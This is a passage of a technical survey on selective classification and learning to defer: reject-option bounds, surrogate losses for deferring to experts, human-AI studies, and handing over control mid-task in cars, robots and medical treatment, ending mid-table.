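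Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose whole-number credit score reaches an unknown cut-off. The training data contain a refusal at 40, an approval at 55 and nothing in between. The cut-off could be anything from 41 to 55, so a classifier that must never err declines to answer for scores from 41 to 54. If the set of candidate rules is finite, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases it declines shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If the set is infinite, there may be no useful guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which any linear classifier that must never err has to decline everything.

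Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tolerate some errors and can therefore start from an ordinary trained network. They chose a target risk because costs are hard to state, and give the example of pricing the disengagement of an autopilot. Their method needs a confidence score that ranks the inputs and a fresh set of labelled examples. It tries a threshold, counts the errors among the examples that pass, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If n examples pass and k of them are wrong, the upper limit b is the solution of:

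Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ′

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The left-hand side is the probability that a network with a true error rate of b makes k or fewer errors, and the equation sets this to the small value δ′. If b is below the target, the method lowers the threshold and answers more; otherwise it raises the threshold. It repeats this about log₂ m times for m examples and divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among the steps.

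With 5,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.001, the search takes 13 steps. Even if 1,000 examples pass the confidence threshold and the network classifies them all correctly, the upper bound b on the error rate is still about 0.9%, so guaranteeing a very low error rate requires a lot of labelled data.

The following results are for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The network had one guess per photograph, and δ was 0.001.

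| Target error | Coverage on test photographs | Error on answered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| 15% | 76.8% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 24.5% |

Raising the target error rate from 5% to 10% lets the network answer on about another 16% of the photographs, and it gets roughly 25% of these wrong. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the best target is probably somewhere between the two. A designer who read c = 0.2 as "20% errors are acceptable" would let the network answer on far too many photographs.

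The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score makes the model decline more inputs than necessary. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores: the network's highest output, and a method that runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, the highest output gave 10% error and the repeated runs gave over 20%. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, and it limits only the average error, so a classifier can meet its target and still do badly on one kind of photograph.

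### When a confidence threshold is not enough

A threshold on confidence is optimal if the confidence is the true probability that the answer is correct. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, show how it can fail when the designer has to choose from a limited family of classifiers. They train a predictor h, which produces an answer, together with a rejector r, which determines whether the system gives it. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. Minimising this loss directly is computationally hard for most families of functions, so they minimise smoother functions that are never less than the loss.

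An example adapted from one of theirs shows the difference. A sensor gives readings spread evenly from 0 to 10. Readings above 6 always mean a fault, and readings from 2 to 6 never do. Below 2 the sensor is unreliable, and 40% of readings come from faulty machines. If the classifier can use only one cut-off, the best is 6, and the natural measure of its confidence is the distance from 6. The unreliable readings are farthest from the cut-off, so they get the highest confidence. A confidence threshold rejects readings near 6 first, although the classifier is always right there.

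With c = 0.2, the best such threshold rejects nothing. The classifier is then wrong on 40% of the lowest fifth of readings, for an average loss of 0.08. A separate rejector can decline every reading below 2 and halve the loss to 0.04. A more flexible predictor could learn that low readings are uncertain and would not need the rejector, so the argument is strongest for simple models. Cortes and colleagues report that their method can do notably better than the best existing confidence-based algorithm.

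### What happens to the rejected case

In all these methods, the classifier's work ends when it declines to answer. *Techniques for Highly Accurate Optical Recognition of Handwritten Characters* (Zheng et al., 2012) describes software for the Chinese census that sent doubtful characters to people for a visual check. It was meant to achieve the lowest error rate with the least human checking. Cortes and colleagues mention further medical tests and a transfer to a customer representative as possible costs of rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a self-driving car that alerts its driver, who they hope is awake.

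The single number c has to include all of this. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, an interruption adds a loss of 0.1, and the person who receives the rejected cases gets 15% of them wrong. Then c should be 0.25. If the person gets 35% wrong, c should be 0.45, and the classifier should answer whenever it is at least 55% sure. Learning to defer replaces the constant with an estimate of the expert's errors. Even an accurate estimate is not enough if the expert may never answer and the loss grows during the wait. Chow's machine also had no way to take back a character it had rejected.

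The person's accuracy may depend on how the system hands over the case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. About 70% of the photographs contain no animal. The system deferred a photograph when the model's score fell within an uncertain range, which happened for about 1% of them. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs the system kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

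The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs on which the model had deferred, chosen so that its predictions were right for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers did not tell participants that the model had deferred on all 80.

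Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people inferred the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the study did not measure how long participants looked at each photograph. Across all conditions, seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Compared with no message, seeing a wrong prediction alone reduced people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9%, while seeing a correct one raised it by only 5.1 points. People already tended to agree with the model on photographs it got right, so there were fewer answers for a correct prediction to change. They also followed the model more when they were unsure.

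The size of this effect depends on the even split between right and wrong predictions. At 57.7%, the model's actual accuracy on deferred photographs, the same gains and losses would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. Above roughly 63%, showing the prediction would help. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other datasets or for experts. Two specialists who took the same test did better when they knew the model had deferred, but otherwise responded somewhat differently. The more durable finding is that a designer cannot calculate the whole system's accuracy from answers people gave when working alone.

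*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested selective prediction with clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. Withholding the system's advice on some cases partly offset the harm that inaccurate advice did to their treatment decisions. According to the paper's full title, false negatives (missed cases) also increased, which a single accuracy figure could hide.

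### Language models that should say "I don't know"

Chow could assume that every character his machine read belonged to a known list, but people ask language models questions that have no answer, rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets containing such questions, and counted a response as an abstention if the model refused to give a definitive answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training to reason through problems in steps reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, helped in practice.

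These results cover models available by June 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models in use in late 2026. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the failures to a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) instead finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. If that is right, training models to act on this information is the more promising remedy.

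*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tries this kind of training. The model receives a reward for answering "I don't know", and each prompt states its size, from 0.2 to 0.8. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds the reward for "I don't know". A reward of 0.8 then gives the same threshold as Chow's rejection cost of 0.2. The developer can adjust the model's caution for each prompt without retraining it.

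The test set for this method has 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. The benchmark has no category for questions that have an answer but are too hard for the model, and the trained model abstains on those as well. Chow's rule treats unanswerable and too-hard questions alike, since it depends only on the chance of being right. For an agent, the reason for abstaining matters, because it should ask for clarification if a premise is missing but pass a very hard mathematics problem to a more capable solver.

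## Learning to defer: models that choose between themselves and an expert

Learning to defer replaces the fixed number in Chow's rule with an estimate of how likely a particular expert is to be wrong on each input. The expert is the person or other model that receives the decision.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed the framework in *Predict Responsibly*, which included the expert's errors in the system's loss. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier without regard to the expert. They then estimated how uncertain the classifier and the expert each were about a case, and gave the case to whichever seemed more reliable.

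### The system loss and the optimal rule

Suppose a hospital has software that reads chest X-rays and can pass any of them to a radiologist. Let x be the X-ray, y the correct diagnosis, h(x) the software's answer and m the radiologist's. The rejector r(x) is 1 if the software passes the X-ray on and 0 if it keeps it. When all errors are equally bad, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as:

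L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. L is therefore the combined error rate of the software and the radiologist, counting each one's errors only on the X-rays they decide. A designer can add a penalty for asking the radiologist, c(x), to the second term. If the whole second term is a constant, the formula reduces to the ordinary reject option.

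The software minimises this loss by deferring when the expert is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer:

P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x)

The radiologist may know things that the X-ray does not show, such as the patient's history, just as Friday's user knew his own intentions. The rejector has to predict from x alone when this extra knowledge will help.

In an invented example, the hospital receives equal numbers of three types of X-ray, and the software's confidence is accurate for all of them. The first rule below hands over any X-ray on which the software is less than 70% sure, and the second is the optimal rule.

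| Type of X-ray | Software is right | Radiologist is right | Confidence cut-off of 0.7 | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 90% | Keep: 95% | Keep: 95% |
| Blurred | 60% | 55% | Hand over: 55% | Keep: 60% |
| After surgery | 80% | 95% | Keep: 80% | Hand over: 95% |
| Average | 78.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The cut-off does worse than either never or always asking the radiologist, because it sends over only the blurred images, which the radiologist reads even less accurately than the software does. A cut-off of 0.9 would also send over the post-surgical images and raise the average to 81.7%. No cut-off can reach 83.3%, since that would require handing over images on which the software's confidence is 80% while keeping others on which it is only 60%.

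If asking the radiologist carries a penalty, the software should hand over an image only when the radiologist's advantage in accuracy is larger than that penalty. The advantage on post-surgical images is 15 percentage points, so the software should hand them over as long as the penalty is less than 0.15 of an error.

### Why direct training fails

A neural network learns through small adjustments to its parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The system loss provides no such direction, because a small adjustment usually leaves every decision unchanged. The error rate stays flat until the decision on some X-ray changes, and then it jumps.

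Finding a good classifier and rejector together can be computationally hard. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies the case in which each divides the inputs with a single flat boundary. It shows that even if some pair of boundaries makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problem, NP and RP, are different, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral, linear programming efficiently finds an error-free boundary whenever one exists.

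The proof uses an expert who always answers no. Suppose the correct answer is yes only for inputs on the positive side of two linear boundaries. A perfect system could use one boundary as its rejector, sending everything on the negative side to the expert, whose "no" is correct there, and use the other boundary to classify the rest. Anyone who could find this rejector and classifier efficiently could also efficiently learn the region where two half-spaces overlap, which computer scientists had already shown to be hard.

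For moderately sized problems, Mozannar and colleagues solve the linear case exactly with integer programming, which searches over the yes-or-no decision for every training example. In a synthetic test with 1,000 examples, where the lowest achievable error was 7.5%, the exact method had an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for their own smooth approximation and 21.4% for the best earlier method. So the approximations used in practice can lose a lot of accuracy, at least with simple models.

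### "Defer" as an extra class

These approximations are called surrogate losses. A surrogate is a smoother function that a network can minimise and that should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag start from cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. They add one output, "defer", to the outputs for the possible diagnoses. A softmax function turns all of these into positive numbers that add up to one, and the network defers if the number for "defer" is the largest. Writing p_y for the correct diagnosis and p_d for "defer", the loss is:

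L_CE = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_d

If the expert got a training example wrong, the second term is zero and the network learns the diagnosis as usual. If the expert got it right, the loss pushes the network towards both the correct diagnosis and deferring to the expert.

Let q be the probability that the expert is right about an input, and η_k the probability that k is the correct diagnosis. The average loss is smallest when:

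p_k = η_k / (1 + q) and p_d = q / (1 + q)

Both outputs have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing η_k with q, as the optimal rule requires. For a post-surgical X-ray, the best diagnosis gets 0.80/1.95 = 0.41 and "defer" gets 0.95/1.95 = 0.49, so the network hands the X-ray to the expert. For a blurred X-ray, the best diagnosis gets 0.39 and "defer" gets 0.35, so the network gives the diagnosis itself.

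Mozannar and Sontag prove that, for any distribution of inputs and any expert, minimising the surrogate over all possible functions also minimises the system loss. A surrogate with this property is called consistent. The guarantee does not cover a network that can represent only some functions or that was trained on only a few thousand examples.

Madras and colleagues use a loss that weights the classifier's loss and the expert's loss by the probability of using each. This loss is not consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag trained a network on photographs with their own version of it, the network learned never to defer. The classifier eventually fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, so its loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same. Never deferring then gave the lowest training loss, even though the classifier still made mistakes on new photographs.

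Raghu and colleagues' method is consistent because its rule needs only accurate estimates of the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag object that it trains the classifier as if the expert did not exist. If the radiologist is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients, a simple classifier trained on all patients may still do badly on both groups because it has to fit both at once. A classifier trained together with the rejector could leave the larger group to the radiologist and specialise in the smaller.

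Mozannar and Sontag tested this idea with linear models on 200 randomly generated problems. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only with a modified loss that ignored the correct label whenever the expert was right. The consistent version did no better than separate training. However, with unlimited data, the modified loss makes p_d equal to q, so the network defers whenever the expert is right more than half the time. In the hospital example, it would hand over every X-ray, for an average accuracy of 80%. They therefore treat the weight on these labels as a setting to tune.

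### Repairing the confidence estimates and the penalty

The extra class also makes the network's confidence hard to interpret. If the output for that class is p_d = q/(1 + q), where q is the expert's accuracy, then q should equal p_d/(1 − p_d), which is a valid probability only if p_d is at most one half. The softmax doesn't keep p_d below that limit, so the network can output 0.6, for example, which would imply that the expert is right 150% of the time.

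Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, instead train each output as a separate yes-or-no classifier. For example, one output estimates the probability that the patient has pneumonia, and another the probability that the expert will be right. Each output is scaled separately between 0 and 1, so the estimate for the expert is always a valid probability, and the loss is still consistent. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) showed that an asymmetric version of the softmax can also give valid probabilities.

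Choosing between the software and the radiologist requires only knowing which is more likely to be right. If consulting the radiologist takes extra time or money, the estimates of how likely each is to be right must also be calibrated, because the decision then depends on whether the radiologist's advantage is 2 percentage points or 15.

The other repair concerns cases that the network has already handed over correctly. Suppose the expert is right and the network puts 0.98 on "defer" and 0.01 on the correct diagnosis. The system makes no error, yet L_CE is 4.63, compared with 1.39 if the network divides its output equally between the two. The loss penalises the network heavily for failing to learn a diagnosis that it does not need. Mozannar and colleagues replace it with:

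L_RS = −2 log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_d)

In the same example this is only 0.02, because either answer is acceptable and their probabilities add. When the expert is wrong, the network still has to learn the diagnosis.

This loss has realizable consistency, which means that if the family of models in use contains an error-free classifier and rejector, minimising the loss finds an error-free pair. The guarantee covers linear models and many neural networks, but it assumes that training reaches the true minimum. The hardness result rules out a convex surrogate (one shaped like a single bowl) with this property, so the loss is not convex and training could in principle stop before reaching that minimum. In the paper's tests with linear models, minimising the loss still achieved zero training error.

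Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is. The paper also described a wider family of losses, one of which has both guarantees for any bounded cost of deferral, including a cost that combines the expert's errors with a fee for asking.

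The practical value of the second guarantee is less certain, because an error-free pair will rarely exist in a field like medicine. On photographs with a simulated expert, systems trained with the 2023 loss were on average 0.8 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the next best method. On datasets with human answers, they did about as well as the best existing method.

### Several experts and the advice they receive

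A hospital may have several experts who could take a case. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) gives the network a separate "defer" output for each expert, and *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) later does the same. A wrong answer from the software or an expert counts as a loss of 1, asking an expert adds a fixed penalty, and the best choice has the lowest expected loss. If the software is right 80% of the time, a specialist 95% with a penalty of 0.10, and a general radiologist 90% with a penalty of 0.02, the expected losses are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12, so the general radiologist should get the case.

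Mao and colleagues prove a bound on the system's excess loss that is specific to the family of models in use. The bound gets looser as experts are added, although more experts can also improve the best achievable accuracy. They tested up to three image classifiers as experts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy was 73.3% with one large expert, 77.1% with a small and a large one, and 78.7% with a small, a medium and a large one. When deferring to larger models carried a larger penalty, adding the third expert raised accuracy only from 76.3% to 76.4%.

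Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable consistency to several experts, both for joint training and for routing, where all the models already exist and the system learns only which one to use. For routing among more than two models, they assume in the proof that at most one model is right about any given input, which is strange because competent models usually agree on easy cases.

Their experiments also show that methods with similar accuracy can create very different workloads for experts. On photographs of house numbers, the new loss had an accuracy of 96.1%, against 95.8% for their earlier one, but it handed over 73% of the photographs, against 21%. The test did not penalize handovers. If it had, the extra accuracy would have been worthwhile only if one error were as bad as roughly 170 handovers. The experts were simulated, and each was always right about its own 30% of the categories.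 A hospital with real radiologists would almost certainly prefer the earlier loss.

In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system also choose what information the expert receives. This advice can change which expert is best. Suppose expert A's error rate falls from 30% to 10% when A sees some background documents, while expert B's falls only from 20% to 18%. If each error counts as 1 and providing the documents adds a penalty of 0.05, the best choice is A with the documents, with an expected loss of 0.15. A system that ignored advice would choose B, with an expected loss of 0.20.

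The obvious surrogate loss multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the choice of advice, and Montreuil and colleagues show that it can lead to the wrong choice. In one of their examples, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The first expert is better because it can be used without advice. But one version of the product surrogate scores the experts 0.60 and 0.40, where lower is better, and picks the second, because the first expert's score includes its high loss with advice even though that option would not be used.

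They instead estimate how often each combination of expert and advice is wrong when a reference expert is right and when that expert is wrong. The reference expert's unaided answer is available for every training example. If a combination is wrong in 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the combination's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The system then adds the fees for each combination to its estimated error and picks the combination with the lowest total.

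The measured gains are small. On FEVER, a set of factual claims that language models had to verify, the average cost at one level of fees was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a method with one output per combination. Montreuil and colleagues report these figures on the same development data they used to choose some of their settings, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new data. All the experts were models. Bondi and colleagues found that people did worse after seeing a wrong prediction, and the framework could in principle handle this effect by treating the prediction as advice that is sometimes better withheld.

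### Experiments with simulated and human experts

Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts in most of their tests. For chest X-rays, their "radiologist" was a program whose chance of giving the right answer depended only on whether the image showed a support device. Their method beat separate training at every level of coverage, but this mainly shows that it can detect a pattern they had built into the simulated expert.

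Their test on CIFAR-10H is more informative because its expert answers come from people. The dataset has 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, each with about fifty labels from online workers. Mozannar and Sontag drew one label at random per photograph to represent an average worker, who was right 95.2% of the time. They used half of the photographs to learn where this worker made mistakes, then predicted the worker's mistakes on another 50,000 photographs that had correct labels but no human answers. They trained the classifier and rejector on all of these photographs, tested them on the remaining 5,000 from CIFAR-10H, and repeated the procedure with ten random splits.

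| Method | Accuracy of the whole system | Share the model kept | Model's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with "defer" as a class | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Separate estimates for model and expert | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The jointly trained system was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the worker alone and handed over about half of the photographs. The system that used separate estimates handed over fewer but was no more accurate than the worker. These figures imply that the worker was right on about 93% of the photographs the joint system handed over, so those photographs were somewhat harder than average. However, the worker is a composite of many people, and a single person's mistakes might be easier or harder to predict.

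Three years later, Mozannar and colleagues used more human data, including labels for chest X-rays and noisy photographs. In two of their datasets, the correct answer was the consensus of several annotators, and the expert was one of those annotators picked at random. The expert's own label therefore helped determine the correct answer, which makes people look more accurate than they are.

In *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) used recorded clinical opinions to study CoDoC, a system that decides when to defer to clinicians without changing the existing diagnostic model. CoDoC learns from past cases which of the model's confidence scores occur where clinicians tend to be more reliable, and it defers new cases with those scores. In the British breast-cancer screening programme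 they studied, two people usually read each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. Compared with this practice, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% at the same rate of missed cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial diagnostic systems, again with no more missed cases.

This is much better evidence for medicine than results from a simulated radiologist, and the reduction in work is large. But CoDoC uses only the confidence score, so it cannot distinguish between two images with the same score, even if clinicians find one much harder to read. The clinicians had also read the images before anyone applied CoDoC to them. A clinician who receives only the one third of mammograms that CoDoC defers may read them differently, as Bondi and colleagues' participants answered differently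 when they knew that the model had deferred.

A more accurate system can also be less fair. Mozannar and Sontag combined a classifier for offensive tweets with a simulated moderator who was right 90% of the time, whether or not a tweet was in African-American English. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in that dialect more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for the moderator alone, but 45 for the combined system when separate confidence estimates decided which of the two should answer. Training with the loss function they proposed did not reduce the gap significantly. Testing the classifier and the moderator separately would not have revealed this larger gap.

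### Comparison with the 2002 model

Scerri and colleagues' model of transfer of control includes almost everything in the deferral loss and several things that basic learning to defer omits.

| Term in the 2002 model | Basic learning to defer |
|---|---|
| Quality of the person's decision | Learned for each input from a record of answers |
| Quality of the agent's decision | Learned for each input |
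| Cost of asking | Optional; may depend on the input |
| Response probability | Absent; the expert always answers |
| Wait cost | Absent, except as an average within the cost of asking |
| Coordination change, such as delaying a meeting | Absent |
| Taking the decision back | Absent; the model's part ends when it defers |
| Effects on the team | Absent; the loss counts each case separately |

The two models agree when the expert always answers at once. No utility is then lost to waiting, so the expected utility of asking is the quality of the expert's decision minus the penalty for asking. A longer strategy cannot improve on a single handover, because the system never has to plan for a late or missing reply. The optimal deferral rule is therefore the special case of the 2002 model where the expert answers at once and the quality of each decision is its probability of being correct.

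Learning to defer adds a way to estimate that probability. Friday's planner treated any answer from its user as correct, whereas a deferral model can learn that a radiologist is excellent on post-surgical images and poor on blurred ones. Learning this takes a lot of data. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 photographs, while each main user of Electric Elves had only about 70 to 110 meetings. An office assistant would have to pool records from many users, and might then learn more about people in general than about its own user.

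Ignoring delay can lead the system to make the wrong choice. The radiologist's advantage on post-surgical images is worth 0.15 of an error. If each minute of waiting does as much harm as 0.01 of an error, an average wait of more than 15 minutes outweighs that advantage, and the software should answer by itself. A designer could add a penalty for the average wait. But the system would fix that penalty when it hands over the case, and could not revise its choice if the radiologist had not replied after half an hour. Later methods that add workload limits or a sequence of decisions relax some of these assumptions.

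Joint training can make it harder for a system to take back a decision it has handed over. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a classifier trained to complement a person may have a high error rate on the cases it hands over, because training did not require it to learn them. If the radiologist never replies, the hospital has to fall back on software that is weakest on the X-rays still waiting. Mozannar and colleagues add an optional term to the loss that trains the classifier on every case, mainly to make better use of scarce data. A system that might have to decide after all would need such a term for safety, even if it slightly reduced accuracy when the experts do reply.

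## Handing over mid-task when people are slow, busy or absent

An X-ray stays the same until a radiologist reads it, but a car keeps moving while it waits for its driver to take over, and what it does in the meantime determines the situation he faces. Basic learning to defer leaves out both the wait and what happens during it. Multi-agent researchers applied the 2002 work on transfer-of-control strategies to vehicles, robots and disaster response, where handovers happen mid-task. From about 2020, machine-learning researchers extended deferral to sequences of decisions.

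### When control may fail to pass

*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) models a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones. On a longer route, the car has to get the driver to take over before it reaches a road it can't handle. Each state in the model records who has control, and each action includes who should have it next. A function ρ gives the probability that an attempted transfer succeeds. Whoever was driving carries on until it does, so the probability of reaching a junction with the person in control is the probability that the car drives itself there multiplied by the probability that the transfer succeeds.

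A second, smaller model supplies ρ. It is a partially observable Markov decision process, so the car has only noisy evidence about its state. The state includes the time remaining, the last message to the driver and what the driver is doing, which the car has to infer from sensors. The car can send another message, usually a more insistent one, or abort. Suppose each message has a 60% chance of getting a distracted driver to take over, independently of the others. The transfer then has a 93.6% chance of working if there is time for three messages, and a 99% chance if there is time for five. Starting earlier therefore improves the car's chances, though it may annoy the driver more.

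Wray and colleagues call a state live if whoever is in control is able to drive there, and a plan strong if it guarantees that the system never leaves the live states. A plan that drives on after three messages is not strong, because 6.4% of the time it enters the unmapped road with nobody competent in control. The guarantee depends on a safe way to abort, and they assume that the car can always pull over. Pulling over serves much the same purpose as postponing a meeting, since it stops the situation from getting worse while nobody competent is available. But the assumption is doubtful in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge. Wray and colleagues tested the combined planner on road data from ten cities and found that the car and driver benefited from sharing the work.

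A system can also get a person's attention and hand over control in separate steps. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues compute plans that specify when an exploring robot should request a supervisor's attention and when it should transfer control to the supervisor.

People who reply promptly can still give bad advice. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, point out that in a disaster the person may see the whole city but lack accurate, timely information about what each agent is facing. In earlier disaster-response simulations, human advice sometimes made the team perform worse. Schurr and colleagues conclude that agents should neither accept nor reject human input blindly, whereas Friday treated any answer from its user as correct.

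Their 2009 paper, *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time Critical Domains*, therefore treats resolving a disagreement as an action that takes an uncertain amount of time and that the agent can break off at any moment. Its planner also works in continuous time. If an agent and a person disagree about which fire to fight, a planner with five-minute steps can abandon the discussion at minute 5 or 10 but not at minute 7, even if that would be best. Smaller steps make the policy more accurate but slow down the computation.

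### Deferring now or one step later

In medicine, a treatment that looks harmless today can lead to a bad outcome months later. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, study a treatment program that regulators do not allow anyone to retrain at each hospital. At every step their method compares two futures. In one the program treats the patient now, and in the other the expert does. Both futures allow for further deferrals later on, so in effect the method asks whether deferral can wait one more step. It defers when:

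P(V_program < V_expert − c) > τ

V is the expected total reward from this step onwards, c is the penalty for using the expert, and τ is the required level of confidence. The rule uses a probability because nobody knows exactly how patients respond to treatment. The method draws many plausible models of the patient from the data and calculates the share in which deferring now is better by more than c. If deferring is better by that much in 80 of 100 models and τ is 0.7, the method defers.

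Their synthetic test shows why looking ahead helps. A simulated patient moves through eight states, and every state gives a reward of 1 except state 6, which gives −5. The program's actions in states 2, 3 and 4 make state 6 more likely. A version of the method that considers only the immediate reward has no reason to defer until the patient is already in state 6. The full version defers earlier, while the expert can still keep the patient out of state 6.

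The table compares total rewards, where higher is better. The one-off method adapts the approach of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel and uses the same treatment program.

| Test | Program alone | Expert alone | One-off deferral | Sequential deferral | Share of steps that the sequential method deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patient | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Simulated diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 40% |
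| HIV, deferring to second-line therapy | 5.8 | 14.1 | 3.3 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, patients with subtype M | 3.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 46% |

The method clearly beat the expert alone in three of the tests. In the first HIV test the margins of error overlap, so the method seems to have matched the expert while deferring to him about a third of the time. One-off deferral did worse in that test than either the program or the expert alone, presumably because switching between two treatments for short-term reasons can be worse than following either consistently. In the diabetes test, where the effects of insulin appear quickly, one-off deferral did almost as well.

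Joshi and colleagues also tell the clinician why the system deferred. They split its uncertainty into a part that more data would reduce and a part that comes from the patient's variability. In their two examples, lack of data accounted for about 1% of the variance, so collecting more records would hardly have helped. In all of these tests, the "clinician" was a treatment policy that took over the moment the system deferred.

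### Two models side by side

Competence-aware systems are robots and vehicles that learn from human feedback how much autonomy to use. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) defines four levels of autonomy, in which a person carries out the action, approves it beforehand, watches and can override it, or isn't involved. The system learns how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override. It then chooses actions and levels together to minimize a total penalty that includes the burden on the person.

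Suppose that taking a robot through a door manually takes a person 10 units of effort, and answering its request to go through alone takes 2. If he refuses, the robot stays where it is and has to ask him to take manual control. If he approves with probability q, the expected effort when the robot asks permission first is 2 + 10(1 − q), which is less than 10 only when q is above 0.2. The robot should therefore hand over straight away at a door where he approves one request in ten, and ask permission at a door where he almost always approves. It may not try a new level of autonomy until a person has allowed it.

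In a simulated campus delivery task, the robot at first asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By the 150th run it no longer asked for approval, but handed 12.5% of its actions to the person and did the rest unsupervised. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to reach that point, or about 375 when the start and destination varied from run to run.

Basich and colleagues prove that the system eventually settles on the most efficient level of autonomy for each action if the person is consistent, permits the intermediate levels, and gives enough feedback in every situation. But which level is most efficient depends on how the person responds. Someone who underestimates the system will keep supervising it more closely than necessary, and someone who approves everything could presumably teach it to work without supervision that it needs.

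Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, start from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to reduce its long-run costs. They take existing drivers, human and machine, and learn only which of them should act at each step. In their model, the cost of a trip is the sum, over all its steps, of:

R(s, a) + K(d) + X(d′, d)

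Here s is the situation on the road, a is the steering action, d is whoever is in control now, and d′ is whoever was in control one step earlier. R is the cost of what happens on the road, K is the cost of having d in control, and X is the cost of switching from d′ to d.

The state has to include the current driver because of the switching cost. Suppose a person driving in heavy traffic lowers the cost by 1 per step compared with the machine, but his attention adds 0.4 per step and each switch adds 1. Handing over for n steps and then taking control back saves 0.6n − 2, so it is worthwhile only if he drives for at least four steps. A rule that minimized the cost of each step separately and ignored switching would hand over even for a single step.

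| | Basich and colleagues | Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues |
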